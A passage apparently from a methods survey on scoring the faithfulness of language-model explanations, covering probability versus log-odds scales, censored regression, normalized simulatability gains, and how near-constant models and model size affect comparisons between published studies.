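For example, two classifiers might choose between "positive" and "negative" and give each class a probability of 0.5 when the input is empty. For one review, the first model's logit for "positive" is 8 and the second's is 2. If the logit for "negative" stays at 0, these are also the log-odds. The evaluator deletes one token (a word or part of a word), which lowers the "positive" logit by 4 in the first model and by 1 in the second, so each model loses half its evidence.

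| How the evaluator measures the fall | First model, 8 to 4 | Second model, 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.9997 − 0.982 = 0.018 | 0.881 − 0.731 = 0.150 |
| Probability, divided by the null difference | 0.035 | 0.393 |
| Logarithm of the probability | 0.018 | 0.186 |
| Log-odds | 4 | 1 |
| Log-odds, divided by their own null difference | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Comprehensiveness is about eight times higher for the second model, although the token is proportionally just as important to the first. Dividing by the null difference raises the ratio to 11. Sufficiency has the opposite bias, because a smaller drop is a better score. If the evaluator keeps only that token, the probabilities again fall by 0.018 and 0.150, so the first model scores better.

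*Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) computes comprehensiveness and sufficiency from the logarithm of the probability. This magnifies small changes near the floor, where a fall from 0.001 to 0.00001 becomes a fall of 4.6, but near the ceiling the logarithm changes about as little as the probability itself. Log-odds magnify small changes at both ends of the scale. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a probability rising from 99 to 99.9999 per cent, which raises the logarithm by only 0.01 but the log-odds by 9.22.

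### Research that compares the two scales

Much of the evidence on probabilities and logits comes from activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's internal activity from one prompt to another and measure how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends measuring the logit difference, the logit of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. In one of its examples, a modest rise in the logit difference at one layer made the probability jump, while later rises barely changed the probability because it was already saturated.

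The choice between probability and logit difference can change which parts of an input look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) used both to score the same interventions on GPT-2 XL, to find where the model recalls facts about a subject. The effects were more concentrated on the subject's last token when measured by probability. A ratio measuring this concentration was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with logit difference. When the researchers corrupted the prompts differently, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, respectively.

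Saturation can also reverse a ranking. Biswas (2026), in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, tested a detector on fake images from many generators. The detector's starting probability was closer to 1 for generators whose fakes it recognized better (correlation 0.998). A first analysis with deletion curves ranked the generators in the opposite order to every other measure.

Biswas therefore replaced the deletion curve with a rank correlation. The new score divides each image into 64 patches, removes one patch at a time, and checks whether the patches the explanation ranks highest change the probability most. Converting probabilities to log-odds never changes their order, so this score is the same on either scale. Noise can still affect it, since changes of 0.0001 and 0.0002 are easy to put in the wrong order.

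Measures of chain-of-thought faithfulness have a similar weakness. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, stopped a model's answer from drawing directly on the prompt, leaving only the written reasoning, and measured how far the answer probabilities moved. When the model was almost certain of its answers, this measure depended strongly on how certain it was, but not in a consistent direction. An alternative measure, the prompt's share of the total gradient (how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each token), varied much more smoothly. This may be because, with two possible answers, saturation multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor, 1 − p, which cancels in the share. But shares always add up to 1, so they would look normal even for a model with almost no sensitivity to anything.

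These studies have no independent record of which parts of the input mattered. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) comes closer to having one. It ranks training documents by their influence on a model, deletes the highest-ranked ones, retrains the model and measures the drop in accuracy. Rankings based on log-odds caused a larger drop than the earlier scores with all three attribution methods it compares, however many documents were removed. Accuracy is not measured in log-odds, so the test did not favour these rankings by design. However, it concerns explanations that point to training data, not to words in the input.

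An explanation should be on the same scale as the model output used to evaluate it. *ContextCite* (2024) explains a language model's statement by removing random sets of source sentences and fitting a linear model to the statement's log-odds, because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1. An evaluator who used probabilities to compute the infidelity of these explanations would penalize them for the difference in units.

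### What log-odds leave unrepaired

Logits are not on a common scale across models. Developers often apply temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant so that the model's confidence better matches its accuracy. Dividing by 4 turns the first model in the table into the second. The predictions and the relative importance of the words stay the same, but comprehensiveness rises from 0.018 to 0.150 and the fall in log-odds shrinks from 4 to 1. The only score that doesn't change is the share of evidence lost, which stays at 0.50.

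Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefov (2022), in *Calibrate to Interpret*, compared explanations of image classifiers before and after this kind of adjustment. They rescaled each deletion curve to start at 1 to make the comparison fair, and concluded that calibration made some explanations more faithful. Rescaling the start is not enough in the example above, where it still gives 0.018 and 0.170 for the same deletion. They also report two results that support their conclusion better. Random explanations produced similar curves before and after calibration, and the share of images on which an explanation beat a random one rose in all but one case. A change of scale alone would be less likely to cause the second result, because that result compares explanations of the same model.

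*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) notes that probabilities have the advantage of a shared 0-to-1 scale when comparing models, but that logits better reveal the parts of a model that push an answer down. Dividing by a reference difference gives logits a shared scale too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports the fraction of the logit difference that an intervention removes, and *A Implies B* (2024) calibrates the logit difference to run between 0 and 1. The equivalent for deletion scores is to divide the fall in log-odds by the null difference in log-odds, though this ratio is unstable when the null difference is small.

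Raw logits are also easy to manipulate. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) added the same quantity, which depended on one corner of the image, to every logit of an image classifier. The classifier's probabilities did not change, but heatmaps computed from its logits were badly distorted. Log-odds and logit differences avoid this because the added quantity cancels. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) generally prefers probabilities for gradient-based attributions, but makes an exception for methods such as Grad-CAM, which can fail when gradients become very small.

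An evaluator may not be able to get logits or precise probabilities. If a service rounds probabilities to two decimals, it reports 0.9997 as 1.00, for which the log-odds are infinite. Estimating the probability by sampling is also hard, because a model that gives one answer with probability 0.9997 would give a different one only about once in 3,000 attempts. Even with unrounded probabilities, converting to log-odds magnifies small errors near 0 and 1 along with the evidence it reveals. For example, mistaking 0.9997 for 0.9999 changes the log-odds by 1.1.

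*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* suggests that evaluators can sometimes measure faithfulness without probabilities. Its test, which correlates changed answers with whether the explanation mentions the inserted word, explained 92 per cent of the variation in scores from the original test, which uses probability shifts. That figure covers many models and prompts, most of which change their answers at least sometimes, so it is weak evidence that the test works for a model that never does.

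Finally, using log-odds does not help if the model's output never changes. If a model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.98 for every triage note, its log-odds are 3.89 for every note, and no deletion changes them.

### Censored regression

When values really are lost at a limit, statisticians often use the Tobit model, a form of regression that treats a value at the limit as "this much or more". It assumes that each case has a hidden score without limits:

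hidden score = prediction from the explanatory variables + normally distributed error

recorded score = hidden score, or the nearest limit if the hidden score lies beyond it

Maximum likelihood estimation then finds the coefficients that make the recorded data most likely. A score inside the limits contributes the probability density of that exact value to the likelihood, and a score at a limit contributes the probability of reaching or passing that limit.

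Suppose two groups answer a question on a scale that stops at 5. Their hidden scores average 4 and 5, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The recorded averages are 3.92 and 4.60, so the true difference of 1 shrinks to 0.68. The ceiling holds 16 per cent of the first group and 50 per cent of the second. If the hidden scores are normally distributed, these shares place the ceiling one standard deviation above the first group's average and at the second's, which recovers the difference of 1.

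The answer depends on the assumptions of normal errors and equal spread, and the data above the ceiling that could test them are missing. *Clipped Matrix Completion* (2018) describes this as a serious drawback when the distribution is uncertain. Ignoring the ceiling can also make predictions less accurate. In simulations in *High-dimensional Censored Regression via the Penalized Tobit Likelihood* (2022), ordinary least-squares models had nearly twice the prediction error of Tobit models, or more, and their errors grew with the share of censored cases.

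*The As-If Machine* (2026) shows a sensible way to report such an analysis. It describes two studies of whether personalized AI scenarios about policy risks change people's attitudes, and tests whether a ceiling could explain the smaller effects in the first. It gives the share of answers at the top of the scale alongside the ordinary and Tobit estimates. For a question on a research agency's budget, under 1 per cent of answers were at the top and the two estimates were 0.12 and 0.13, so a ceiling was not hiding a larger effect. In the second study, the scenarios raised the share of answers at the top by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were higher than the ordinary ones.

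The Tobit model can be applied to faithfulness scores when a service rounds its probabilities. A reported 1.00 means a probability of at least 0.995, or log-odds of at least 5.3, so an evaluator can treat those log-odds as censored at 5.3. For the first model's deletion, the evaluator can conclude from the reported 1.00 and 0.98 only that the log-odds fell by at least 1.1, although they actually fell by 4. With the Tobit model, the evaluator could estimate the rest of the fall from the other inputs, provided that log-odds are roughly normally distributed across inputs.

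A Tobit model does not suit a comprehensiveness score of 0 from a model that ignores its input. That 0 is the true value, but a Tobit model with a floor at 0 would treat it as a hidden negative number. A Tobit model also does not suit scores that the evaluator has capped at 1 if the uncapped scores still exist, because the evaluator can use those instead.

### Harder and more varied test cases

Test designers usually prefer to prevent a ceiling by adding harder questions and a floor by adding easier ones. The new questions must measure the same ability as the old ones, or the wider spread of marks will reflect something else.

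For deletion scores, the evaluator can make the test harder by deleting more of the input. If the evaluator deletes all the evidence from the reviews given to the two classifiers above, their probabilities fall by 0.50 and 0.38, which are much closer than the drops of 0.018 and 0.150 from the smaller deletion. Using reviews with weaker evidence would also keep the first model out of the flat part of its scale. However, larger deletions produce stranger text, and choosing inputs by the model's confidence restricts the range of confidence in the sample.

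In tests that insert words into the input, the faithfulness score depends on how often the model's answer changes. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, random insertions rarely changed the answer, and predictions were more confident when the model wrote its explanation first. The paper derives how this imbalance between changed and unchanged answers affects the correlation between whether an inserted word changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. If explanations mention 80 per cent of the words that change the answer and 40 per cent of those that do not, the correlation is 0.41 when half of all insertions change the answer, but 0.18 when only 5 per cent do.

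The paper's alternative, F-AUROC, keeps the two mention rates separate. It is computed by prompting the model for explanations of different lengths, plotting the two rates for each length, and measuring the area under the resulting curve. An area of 0.5 means that mentions don't help predict whether a word changed the answer. The single pair of rates above gives an area of 0.70, however rare the changes are. For a constant model, the first rate is undefined because no inserted word changes the answer. More varied insertions might reveal that the model responds to something, but if it is truly constant, no test case will make the rate defined.

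The simplest remedy from psychometrics is to report the share of cases at the ceiling and the share at the floor, which requires no assumptions about hidden values. This works for both the model's probabilities and the final faithfulness scores.

### Correcting for the remaining headroom

Another approach divides an improvement by the largest improvement that was possible. Mayne and colleagues use it in their test of whether explanations help an observer predict a model's answers:

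normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

A score of 1 means the explanations led to perfect predictions, 0 means they did not help, and a negative score means they misled the observer.

The researchers turned seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, into 7,000 pairs of similar questions. In six of the datasets, they took both questions from real records that differed in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. Each of 18 language models answered the first question and explained its answer. Five observer models, four of them from the 18, then predicted that model's answer to the second question, once with the explanation and once without.

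Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalized gains of 11.0 to 36.5 per cent. The table shows both extremes and two Gemini models.

| Explained model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain in points | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
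| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 8.1 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% |

Normalization puts Gemini 3 Flash ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, although their confidence intervals overlap. It changes little else of importance, because accuracy without explanations was between 64 and 75 per cent for all 18 models, so each model's explanations had similar room to raise it.

The choice of observer mattered more. Explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the weakest observer, from 65.0 to 76.9 per cent, and that of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, from 79.4 to 84.2 per cent. The first gain is 2.5 times the second. Dividing each gain by the headroom gives 34 and 23 per cent, which removes only part of the difference. Evaluators therefore need to use the same observers for every model they compare.

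A normalized gain of 35 per cent does not mean that an explanation is 35 per cent faithful, because most of the gain can occur without the model's own account. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer, the normalized gain was still 28 to 33 per cent, compared with 30 to 36 per cent for the model's own explanations. They take the difference, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, as evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack.

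Some of the gain came from correcting the observers' tendency to predict changes that did not happen. When a model kept its answer, observers without explanations wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 per cent of the time, depending on the observer. With explanations, they did so 12 to 20 per cent of the time. If a model's answers barely vary, any text that persuaded observers to expect the same answer again would raise their accuracy, whether or not it gave the true reason.

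### Models that answer inconsistently

The formula assumes an observer could predict a model's answers with 100 per cent accuracy, which is impossible if the model gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues ran two models many times to find their usual answer to each question, then calculated the score of an imaginary observer who always predicted that answer. This gave a maximum normalized gain of 77.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 91.0 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were 35.6 and 34.9 per cent, so inconsistency explains only a minor part of the shortfall. These gains are 46 and 38 per cent of the respective maximums, a wider gap between the models than in the original scores.

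Counting how often a model's answers agree across reruns would underestimate how accurately an observer can predict them. If a model gives its usual answer to each yes-or-no question 90 per cent of the time, an observer who predicts that answer will be right 90 per cent of the time, but two runs will agree only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 per cent of the time. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) found the same problem with using agreement between two human markers as the ceiling for essay-grading software. In one simulation with noisy markers, their agreement was 0.683 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but software that knew every essay's true score would have reached 0.890 against the markers' average.

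Uto estimates the ceiling as the square root of the reliability of the human marks. The noise correction for faithfulness correlation divides by the same kind of ceiling.

### When almost no headroom is left

Suppose a near-constant model gives the same answer to 98 per cent of questions, and an observer who knows this always predicts that answer. If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 98 to 99 per cent, the normalized gain is 1/2, or 50 per cent. If explanations of a more responsive model raise accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, the normalized gain is 10/30, or 33 per cent. The near-constant model scores higher, even though its explanations add only two correct predictions in a test of 200 questions, compared with 20 for the more responsive model.

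The two results also differ in how easily chance could produce them. If the explanations corrected two predictions and changed no others, useless explanations that changed two predictions at random would do as well a quarter of the time. For the responsive model, the explanations might have corrected 30 predictions and made 10 correct ones wrong. Random changes to 40 predictions would do that well about once in 1,000 tests.

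The normalized gain cannot exceed 100 per cent, but it can fall to −233 per cent when the starting accuracy is 70 per cent, and to −4,900 per cent when it is 98 per cent. A few misleading explanations of a near-constant model could therefore dominate an average across models.

Mayne and colleagues warn that the score varies more when its denominator is small, and they chose questions with a mix of correct answers. This does not guarantee a mix of model answers, because a near-constant model gives almost the same answer every time, whatever the correct one is. An evaluator could instead choose equal numbers of questions where the model gives its usual answer and where it gives a different one. The observer's accuracy without explanations would then be near 50 per cent, and the test would measure whether explanations identify the exceptions. If the model departs from its usual answer on 2 per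 cent of questions, finding 100 exceptions takes about 5,000 questions.

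## Comparing models of different competence

Null differences, random baselines and noise estimates make scores from different models easier to compare. The evaluator still has to decide which inputs to use and whether to adjust for differences in the models' accuracy. Each of the four designs below depends on an assumption that can fail.

### Using only inputs that every model responds to

The evaluator deletes all the words from each input, measures how much each model's output changes, and keeps only the inputs for which every model's output changes by at least a minimum amount. This prevents a near-constant model from scoring low because of inputs that barely affect its output. The result applies to the discarded inputs only if explanations are equally faithful on them.

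Suppose a strong model responds to 900 of 1,000 film reviews and a weak model to 150, with 140 in common. If the weak model responds only to blunt words such as "awful", the shared reviews all contain such words, and almost any attribution method can find them. Explanations might then name the right word in 95 per cent of the shared reviews for both models. A test limited to those reviews would score the models equally, even if the strong model's explanations were right for only 70 per cent of the other 760 reviews it responds to.

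The evaluator should not select inputs by deleting the words that the explanation highlighted, because that would keep the explanation's successes and discard its failures. Noise can also bias the selection. Suppose a constant model's outputs vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the evaluator keeps inputs with a null difference above 0.02. About 8 per cent will pass by chance, usually with an unusually high output on the full text. If the evaluator reuses that output to calculate comprehensiveness, even a useless explanation gets a normalized score of about 0.5. Using separate runs for selection and scoring brings the average comprehensiveness back to 0.

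### Matching models on accuracy

An evaluator can also compare models that perform equally well, for example by pairing a small model with an early checkpoint (a version saved during training) of a large one. Alternatively, the evaluator can give the large model harder questions until its accuracy falls to the small model's level. Both methods assume that equally accurate models are similarly responsive to their input.

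Results from Mayne and colleagues show how badly this can fail. They published each model's accuracy on the six datasets with known answers, and three of the models averaged almost the same:

| Model | Average accuracy | Normalized simulatability gain |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.8% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.8% | 15.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.5% | 34.9% |

Qwen3-0.6B almost always chose the same class. Its accuracy was 75.3 per cent on breast cancer recurrence and 24.4 per cent on bank marketing, which is consistent with repeating the common answer on the first dataset and the rare answer on the second. Evaluators who match models on accuracy should therefore also check that the models' answers vary about as much as each other's.

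Comparing checkpoints is also difficult because explanations can change while accuracy stays the same, as Carton and colleagues found with RoBERTa. Mayne and colleagues tested successive checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open language model, and found that the normalized gain stayed flat or fell during the early stages of training, then rose during the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. A gap between a large model's early checkpoint and a finished small model could therefore come from the stage of training rather than from size.

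Harder questions also come with different texts, and random deletions may have a different effect on those texts, so each set of questions needs its own random baseline.

### Adjusting for accuracy by regression

With enough models, the evaluator can keep them all and adjust for accuracy statistically:

score = a + b × size + c × accuracy

Here b is the effect of size among equally accurate models. Suppose large models average 90 per cent accuracy and a faithfulness score of 0.70, while small ones average 60 per cent and 0.40. If the score rises by 0.01 for each percentage point of accuracy within both groups, the difference in accuracy accounts for the whole gap in scores (30 × 0.01 = 0.30), and the estimated effect of size is zero.

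Whether that is right depends on why the score rises with accuracy. If the rise is built into the score, as with Bentham and colleagues' corrected same-answer rate, the adjustment removes an error. But competence may itself make explanations more faithful, for instance because a model that has learned the task relies on a few clear cues that are easy to report. The adjustment then removes a real effect of size. The regression gives b = 0 in both cases.

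A bank choosing between two models should not adjust for accuracy, because it will get the more accurate model's explanations along with its accuracy. A researcher asking whether size matters apart from accuracy should adjust for it. If the concern is that outputs barely vary, the null difference measures this directly, and accuracy is a poor substitute.

Regressions across models also tend to rest on few data points. In Mayne and colleagues' results, the correlation between accuracy and normalized gain is 0.44 across all 18 models, but −0.48 without three small models (Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 3 1B). Neither correlation is statistically distinguishable from zero. If every large model is more accurate than every small one, the regression also has to extrapolate, because the data contain no large and small models with the same accuracy.

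### Declaring a model not measurable

Sometimes the evaluator should give no score. This design assumes that the evaluator set a minimum response in advance and measured each model precisely enough to tell whether it met that minimum.

If a model's outputs barely vary, the published table should leave its faithfulness score blank and give the reason. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model scores 0.60, a 70-billion one scores 0.62, and a 1-billion one gives nearly constant outputs. Entering 0 for the smallest model would make faithfulness appear to rise steeply with size. A blank means only that faithfulness could not be measured with the score and inputs used. More runs might make measurement possible if the outputs vary slightly, but not if they are constant.

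### Model size and self-written edits

Researchers disagree about whether larger models explain themselves more faithfully, and they have used scores that react to near-constant outputs in different ways.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (September 2026) reports one of the largest effects. Ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, classified a text and then edited it as little as possible to change their own answer. The faithfulness score is the share of edits that changed the model's answer when it classified the edited text. Each doubling of model size about doubled the odds that an edit changed the answer (odds ratio 2.00, 95 per cent interval 1.68 to 2.40).

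A model that always gives the same answer would score 0 on this test, however well it edited. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored close to that on film reviews, with success rates of 3.0 to 6.0 per cent depending on the prompt. With the basic prompt, it rewrote about half of each review, measured by edit distance, but its answer changed only 3.0 per cent of the time. This suggests that the model gives nearly the same answer to every review, although its edits may also have been bad. The paper doesn't report the model's accuracy or how often it gave each answer, which would help to distinguish these explanations. Another check would be to give the small model reviews edited by a large one. If its answer still didn't change, its own editing could not be the main problem.

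Most of the rise occurred among the small models. Averaged over both model families, both datasets and all three prompts, the success rate rose by about 21 percentage points per doubling in model size up to 7 or 8 billion parameters, and about 4 points per doubling after that. Some of the slowdown is a ceiling effect, since several large models already succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The interval for the odds ratio is probably too narrow, because the same ten models appear under every combination of dataset and prompt. The paper calls these analyses descriptive.

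Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, found no such rise. They were studying quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, but also tested six models at full precision. The table compares success rates on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, for the four Qwen 2.5 sizes that both papers cover. The September study's figures are for its basic prompt.

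| Qwen 2.5 size | September 2026 study | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| 14B | 84.4% | 67.2% |
| 32B | 94.7% | 64.2% |
| 72B | 93.7% | 61.2% |

The tasks differed. In the September study, models judged only whether one sentence follows from the other, while Wang and colleagues used three labels and had the model pick out keywords before editing. The smallest model Wang and colleagues tested had 7 billion parameters, so their results do not cover the smaller sizes, where the rise in the September study was steepest and near-constant outputs are most likely.

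### Model size and what explanations mention

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* covers 75 models from 13 families and reports that faithfulness rose with task accuracy on every score, and with model size within families. Its tests insert a random adjective or adverb into a question and check whether the explanation mentions it. The simplest score is the share of answer-changing words that the explanation mentions, but a model can score 100% by copying the whole question. The correlation-based test avoids this by checking whether explanations more often mention words that changed the answer than words that did not.

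That correlation is lower when insertions rarely change the answer. On a dataset that asks which of two sentences violates common sense, even Qwen 2.5 72B changed its answer after only 1.4 per cent of insertions. In the earlier example, with mention rates of 80 and 40 per cent, changes that rare would cut the correlation from 0.41 to 0.10. Small models could therefore get low correlations because their answers rarely change, but so could large models that aren't distracted by random words.

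F-AUROC, the area under the curve of the two mention rates, does not have this problem and, if anything, favours a near-constant model. It counts only the area at or above the chance line, so the score cannot fall below 0.5 and random errors can only raise it. With 20 answer-changing words and a single explanation length, explanations that mention words at random half the time would average about 0.52. Near-constant outputs are therefore unlikely to have caused the rise in F-AUROC with model size.

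The rise could still partly reflect a better ability to follow instructions about explanation length. A model that doesn't follow them produces a single point instead of a curve, which usually gives a smaller area. The smallest models also often failed to give valid answers, leaving few cases to score.

The paper cautions that a competent model can explain its answers correctly without reporting on its own reasoning. On common-sense questions, a good model may reach its answer much as a person would, so if its training also taught it to write explanations that people find plausible, those explanations will often be correct. The same model might not be faithful when its real reasons are ones that people would object to.

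*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) found almost no relation between faithfulness and model size among 12 open-weight reasoning models (R² = 0.07). Young added hints that pointed to a wrong answer to 498 multiple-choice questions, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured option B. When a model switched to the hinted answer, a separate model judged whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The rate of acknowledgement ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

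Near-constant outputs cannot explain this result. Without hints, even the weakest model answered 67.7 per cent of the questions correctly, and hints changed 20 to 45 per cent of each model's answers. How size is measured matters more. Half of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each word, and Young counted only the parameters in use, so DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale counts as 37 billion instead of 685 billion. Using total parameters, Young's published figures give an R² of 0.55 across the 11 models whose size is public. Accuracy gives an R² of 0.47 across all 12. Because there are only 12 models, from nine developers, differences in training could account for either relation.

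Young scored each model only on the answers that hints had changed, so each model faced a different set of cases. Models acknowledged 79.4 per cent of hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5 per cent of hints about an answer they had supposedly given before. Suppose two models both acknowledge 80 per cent of the first kind and 36 per cent of the second. If stolen-key hints make up 80 per cent of one model's cases and 20 per cent of the other's, and the rest are about earlier answers, their overall scores will be 71 and 45 per cent. Averaging the rates for each kind of hint with equal weight would remove this difference.

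The ranking also depended on the judge. A method that combined keyword rules with a panel of three models moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first.

Wang and colleagues used another hint test, in which an explanation fails only if the hint changes the answer and the explanation leaves the hint out (described in Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*). On the sentence pairs, the pass rate rose from 52.6 per cent for Llama 3 8B to 87.0 per cent for the 70B version. A model that ignores every hint passes every time, so the larger model may have been better at resisting hints rather than at reporting them.

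### Model size and internal consistency

Parcalabescu and Frank's own score, CC-SHAP, works without editing the question. It uses SHAP to measure how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, and then compares the two patterns. They tested 11 open models on five tasks and could neither detect nor rule out a relation with model size. They also argue that existing tests, including theirs, measure whether a model is consistent with itself, which is necessary for a faithful explanation but does not guarantee one.

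If a model's answer never changes, every word contributes 0 to it and CC-SHAP has no pattern to compare. If the answer barely changes, estimation errors can outweigh the real contributions, because CC-SHAP estimates contributions from a random sample of word combinations. This would tend to lower the scores of small models whose answers barely vary, but CC-SHAP does not consistently favour large models. In Wang and colleagues' results, Qwen 2.5 scored 0.04 at 7B and 0.80 at 72B on common-sense questions, while Llama 3 scored 0.75 at 8B and 0.41 at 70B on health claims.

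CC-SHAP can also contradict the hint test. When Wang and colleagues reduced Qwen 2.5 14B to 4-bit precision with one method, its hint test pass rate on the sentence pairs fell from 90.0 to 41.8 per cent, while its CC-SHAP score rose from 0.82 to 0.90. A researcher could therefore conclude that compression made the model's explanations much less faithful or slightly more faithful, depending on which measure they used.

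*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares how much each concept in a question affects a model's answer with how often the model's explanations mention it as an influence. Mayne and colleagues summarize its finding on size as negative, meaning larger models were less faithful. If the small models' answers barely varied, noise would determine which concepts seemed to affect them, and the small models would tend to look less faithful instead. Near-constant answers could produce the negative trend only if they came from the large models. This can happen on sensitive questions if cautious models always decline to choose.

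### Where the size trend levels off

In their own simulatability study, Mayne and colleagues found that normalized gain rose with model size only among weaker models. Qwen 3's gain rose at every step, from 11.0 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters through 15.8, 24.2, 29.2 and 33.9 to 35.6 per cent at 32 billion. Gemma 3's rose from 17.5 per cent at 1 billion to 36.5 at 4 billion, then levelled off at about 34 or 35. Among the proprietary models, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 28.4 per cent, below the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 33.8. The researchers concluded that weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size stops mattering beyond a modest level of capability.

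Near-constant answers probably affect the score of Qwen3-0.6B, at the bottom of the Qwen series. They are less likely to have caused the rise in scores from 8 to 32 billion parameters, where the confidence intervals do not overlap.

The study also found that 15.1 per cent of Qwen3-0.6B's explanations and 7.4 per cent of Qwen3-32B's led all five observers to the wrong prediction. Counting these cases can reveal false explanations from a model whose outputs barely vary. If such a model says that a patient's age decided its diagnosis, observers will wrongly expect a new diagnosis when the age changes.

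### A comparison of three models

Suppose an evaluator wants to compare explanations from three film-review classifiers. Model A is competent, model B is a compressed version of it, and model C is constant. A service runs all three and returns slightly different probabilities each time it scores the same review.

The evaluator first screens the models on 800 reviews, half of them positive. A labels 400 reviews positive, while B and C label all 800 positive. B and C are therefore both 50 per cent accurate, and matching models on accuracy would pair them. But B's probability of "positive" is about 0.66 for the reviews that A labels positive and about 0.58 for the others, so raising B's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.62 would make it nearly as accurate as A. C's probability stays at 0.80 apart from noise. When every review is run twice, the differences between runs have a standard deviation of 0.014,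 so the noise in a single run has a standard deviation of 0.014 / √2 ≈ 0.01.

The evaluator uses comprehensiveness on the probability scale, because counting changed answers would be useless for B, whose answer never changes. Saturation is mild, since none of the average probabilities is close to 0 or 1, so the probability scale is suitable. The test covers the 400 reviews that all three models classify as positive. For each review, the evaluator deletes 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the words, in the explanation's order and in 20 random orders, and averages the falls in probability.

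The evaluator then subtracts the random score and divides by the null difference. Both steps use averages over all 400 reviews because B's null difference on a single review is too small to divide by. Before the test, the evaluator decided to score a model only if its average null difference was at least ten times its standard error.

| | A, competent | B, compressed | C, constant |
|---|---|---|---|
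| Null difference | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.0005 |
| Standard error of null difference | 0.005 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 |
| Comprehensiveness, explanation | 0.26 | 0.027 | 0.0004 |
| Comprehensiveness, random | 0.18 | 0.018 | 0.0002 |
| Explanation minus random | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.0002 |
| Divided by null difference | 0.20 | 0.225 | 0.40 |
| 95% interval | 0.17 to 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.26 | Any value |

A's explanations look almost ten times as good as B's on the raw scores. C seems to have the best explanations after the division, but its ratio of 0.40 is one noisy number divided by another. C's null difference is smaller than its standard error, so the data do not rule out any value for the ratio.

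The evaluator computes the intervals by resampling whole reviews, because deletions from the same review tend to give similar results. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* did the same for its inserted words, since on one dataset 20,000 edits came from only 999 questions. B's score is 0.025 higher than A's, and the interval for the difference is about −0.02 to 0.07. If the evaluator decided in advance that a difference smaller than 0.10 would not matter, the two models' explanations can be treated as equally faithful by this score.

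The best possible explanation may beat random rankings by more in one model than in the other, so the evaluator also searches for the best word order on 40 short reviews. Each of B's outputs is averaged over 100 runs so that the search does not choose an order that scored well by chance. On the same scale as the table, the best order beats random by 0.40 in A and by 0.45 in B. If the short reviews are typical, both models' explanations achieve half of the possible gain over random.

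A and B show no important difference on reviews that A classifies as positive, and C cannot be compared with either. C's explanations may be faithful, and the infidelity metric could still distinguish a correct attribution for C from a wrong one.

### What to disclose

A reader needs the following to check a comparison like this one:

- the formula for the score, whether higher is better, and whether it uses probabilities, log-odds or changed answers
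- how the evaluator removed words, and what counted as an empty input
- each model's accuracy, the share of each answer it gave, and the spread of its outputs on complete and shortened inputs
- the null difference and random score for each model, plus the best and worst attainable scores if the evaluator rescaled by them
- every rule for dropping inputs or models, when the evaluator set it, and how many inputs remained
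- how the evaluator estimated noise, including what changed between repeated runs
- the uncorrected scores beside the corrected ones, with intervals for the differences between models
- the number of clipped, capped and undefined scores, and the name of every model that the evaluator could not measure
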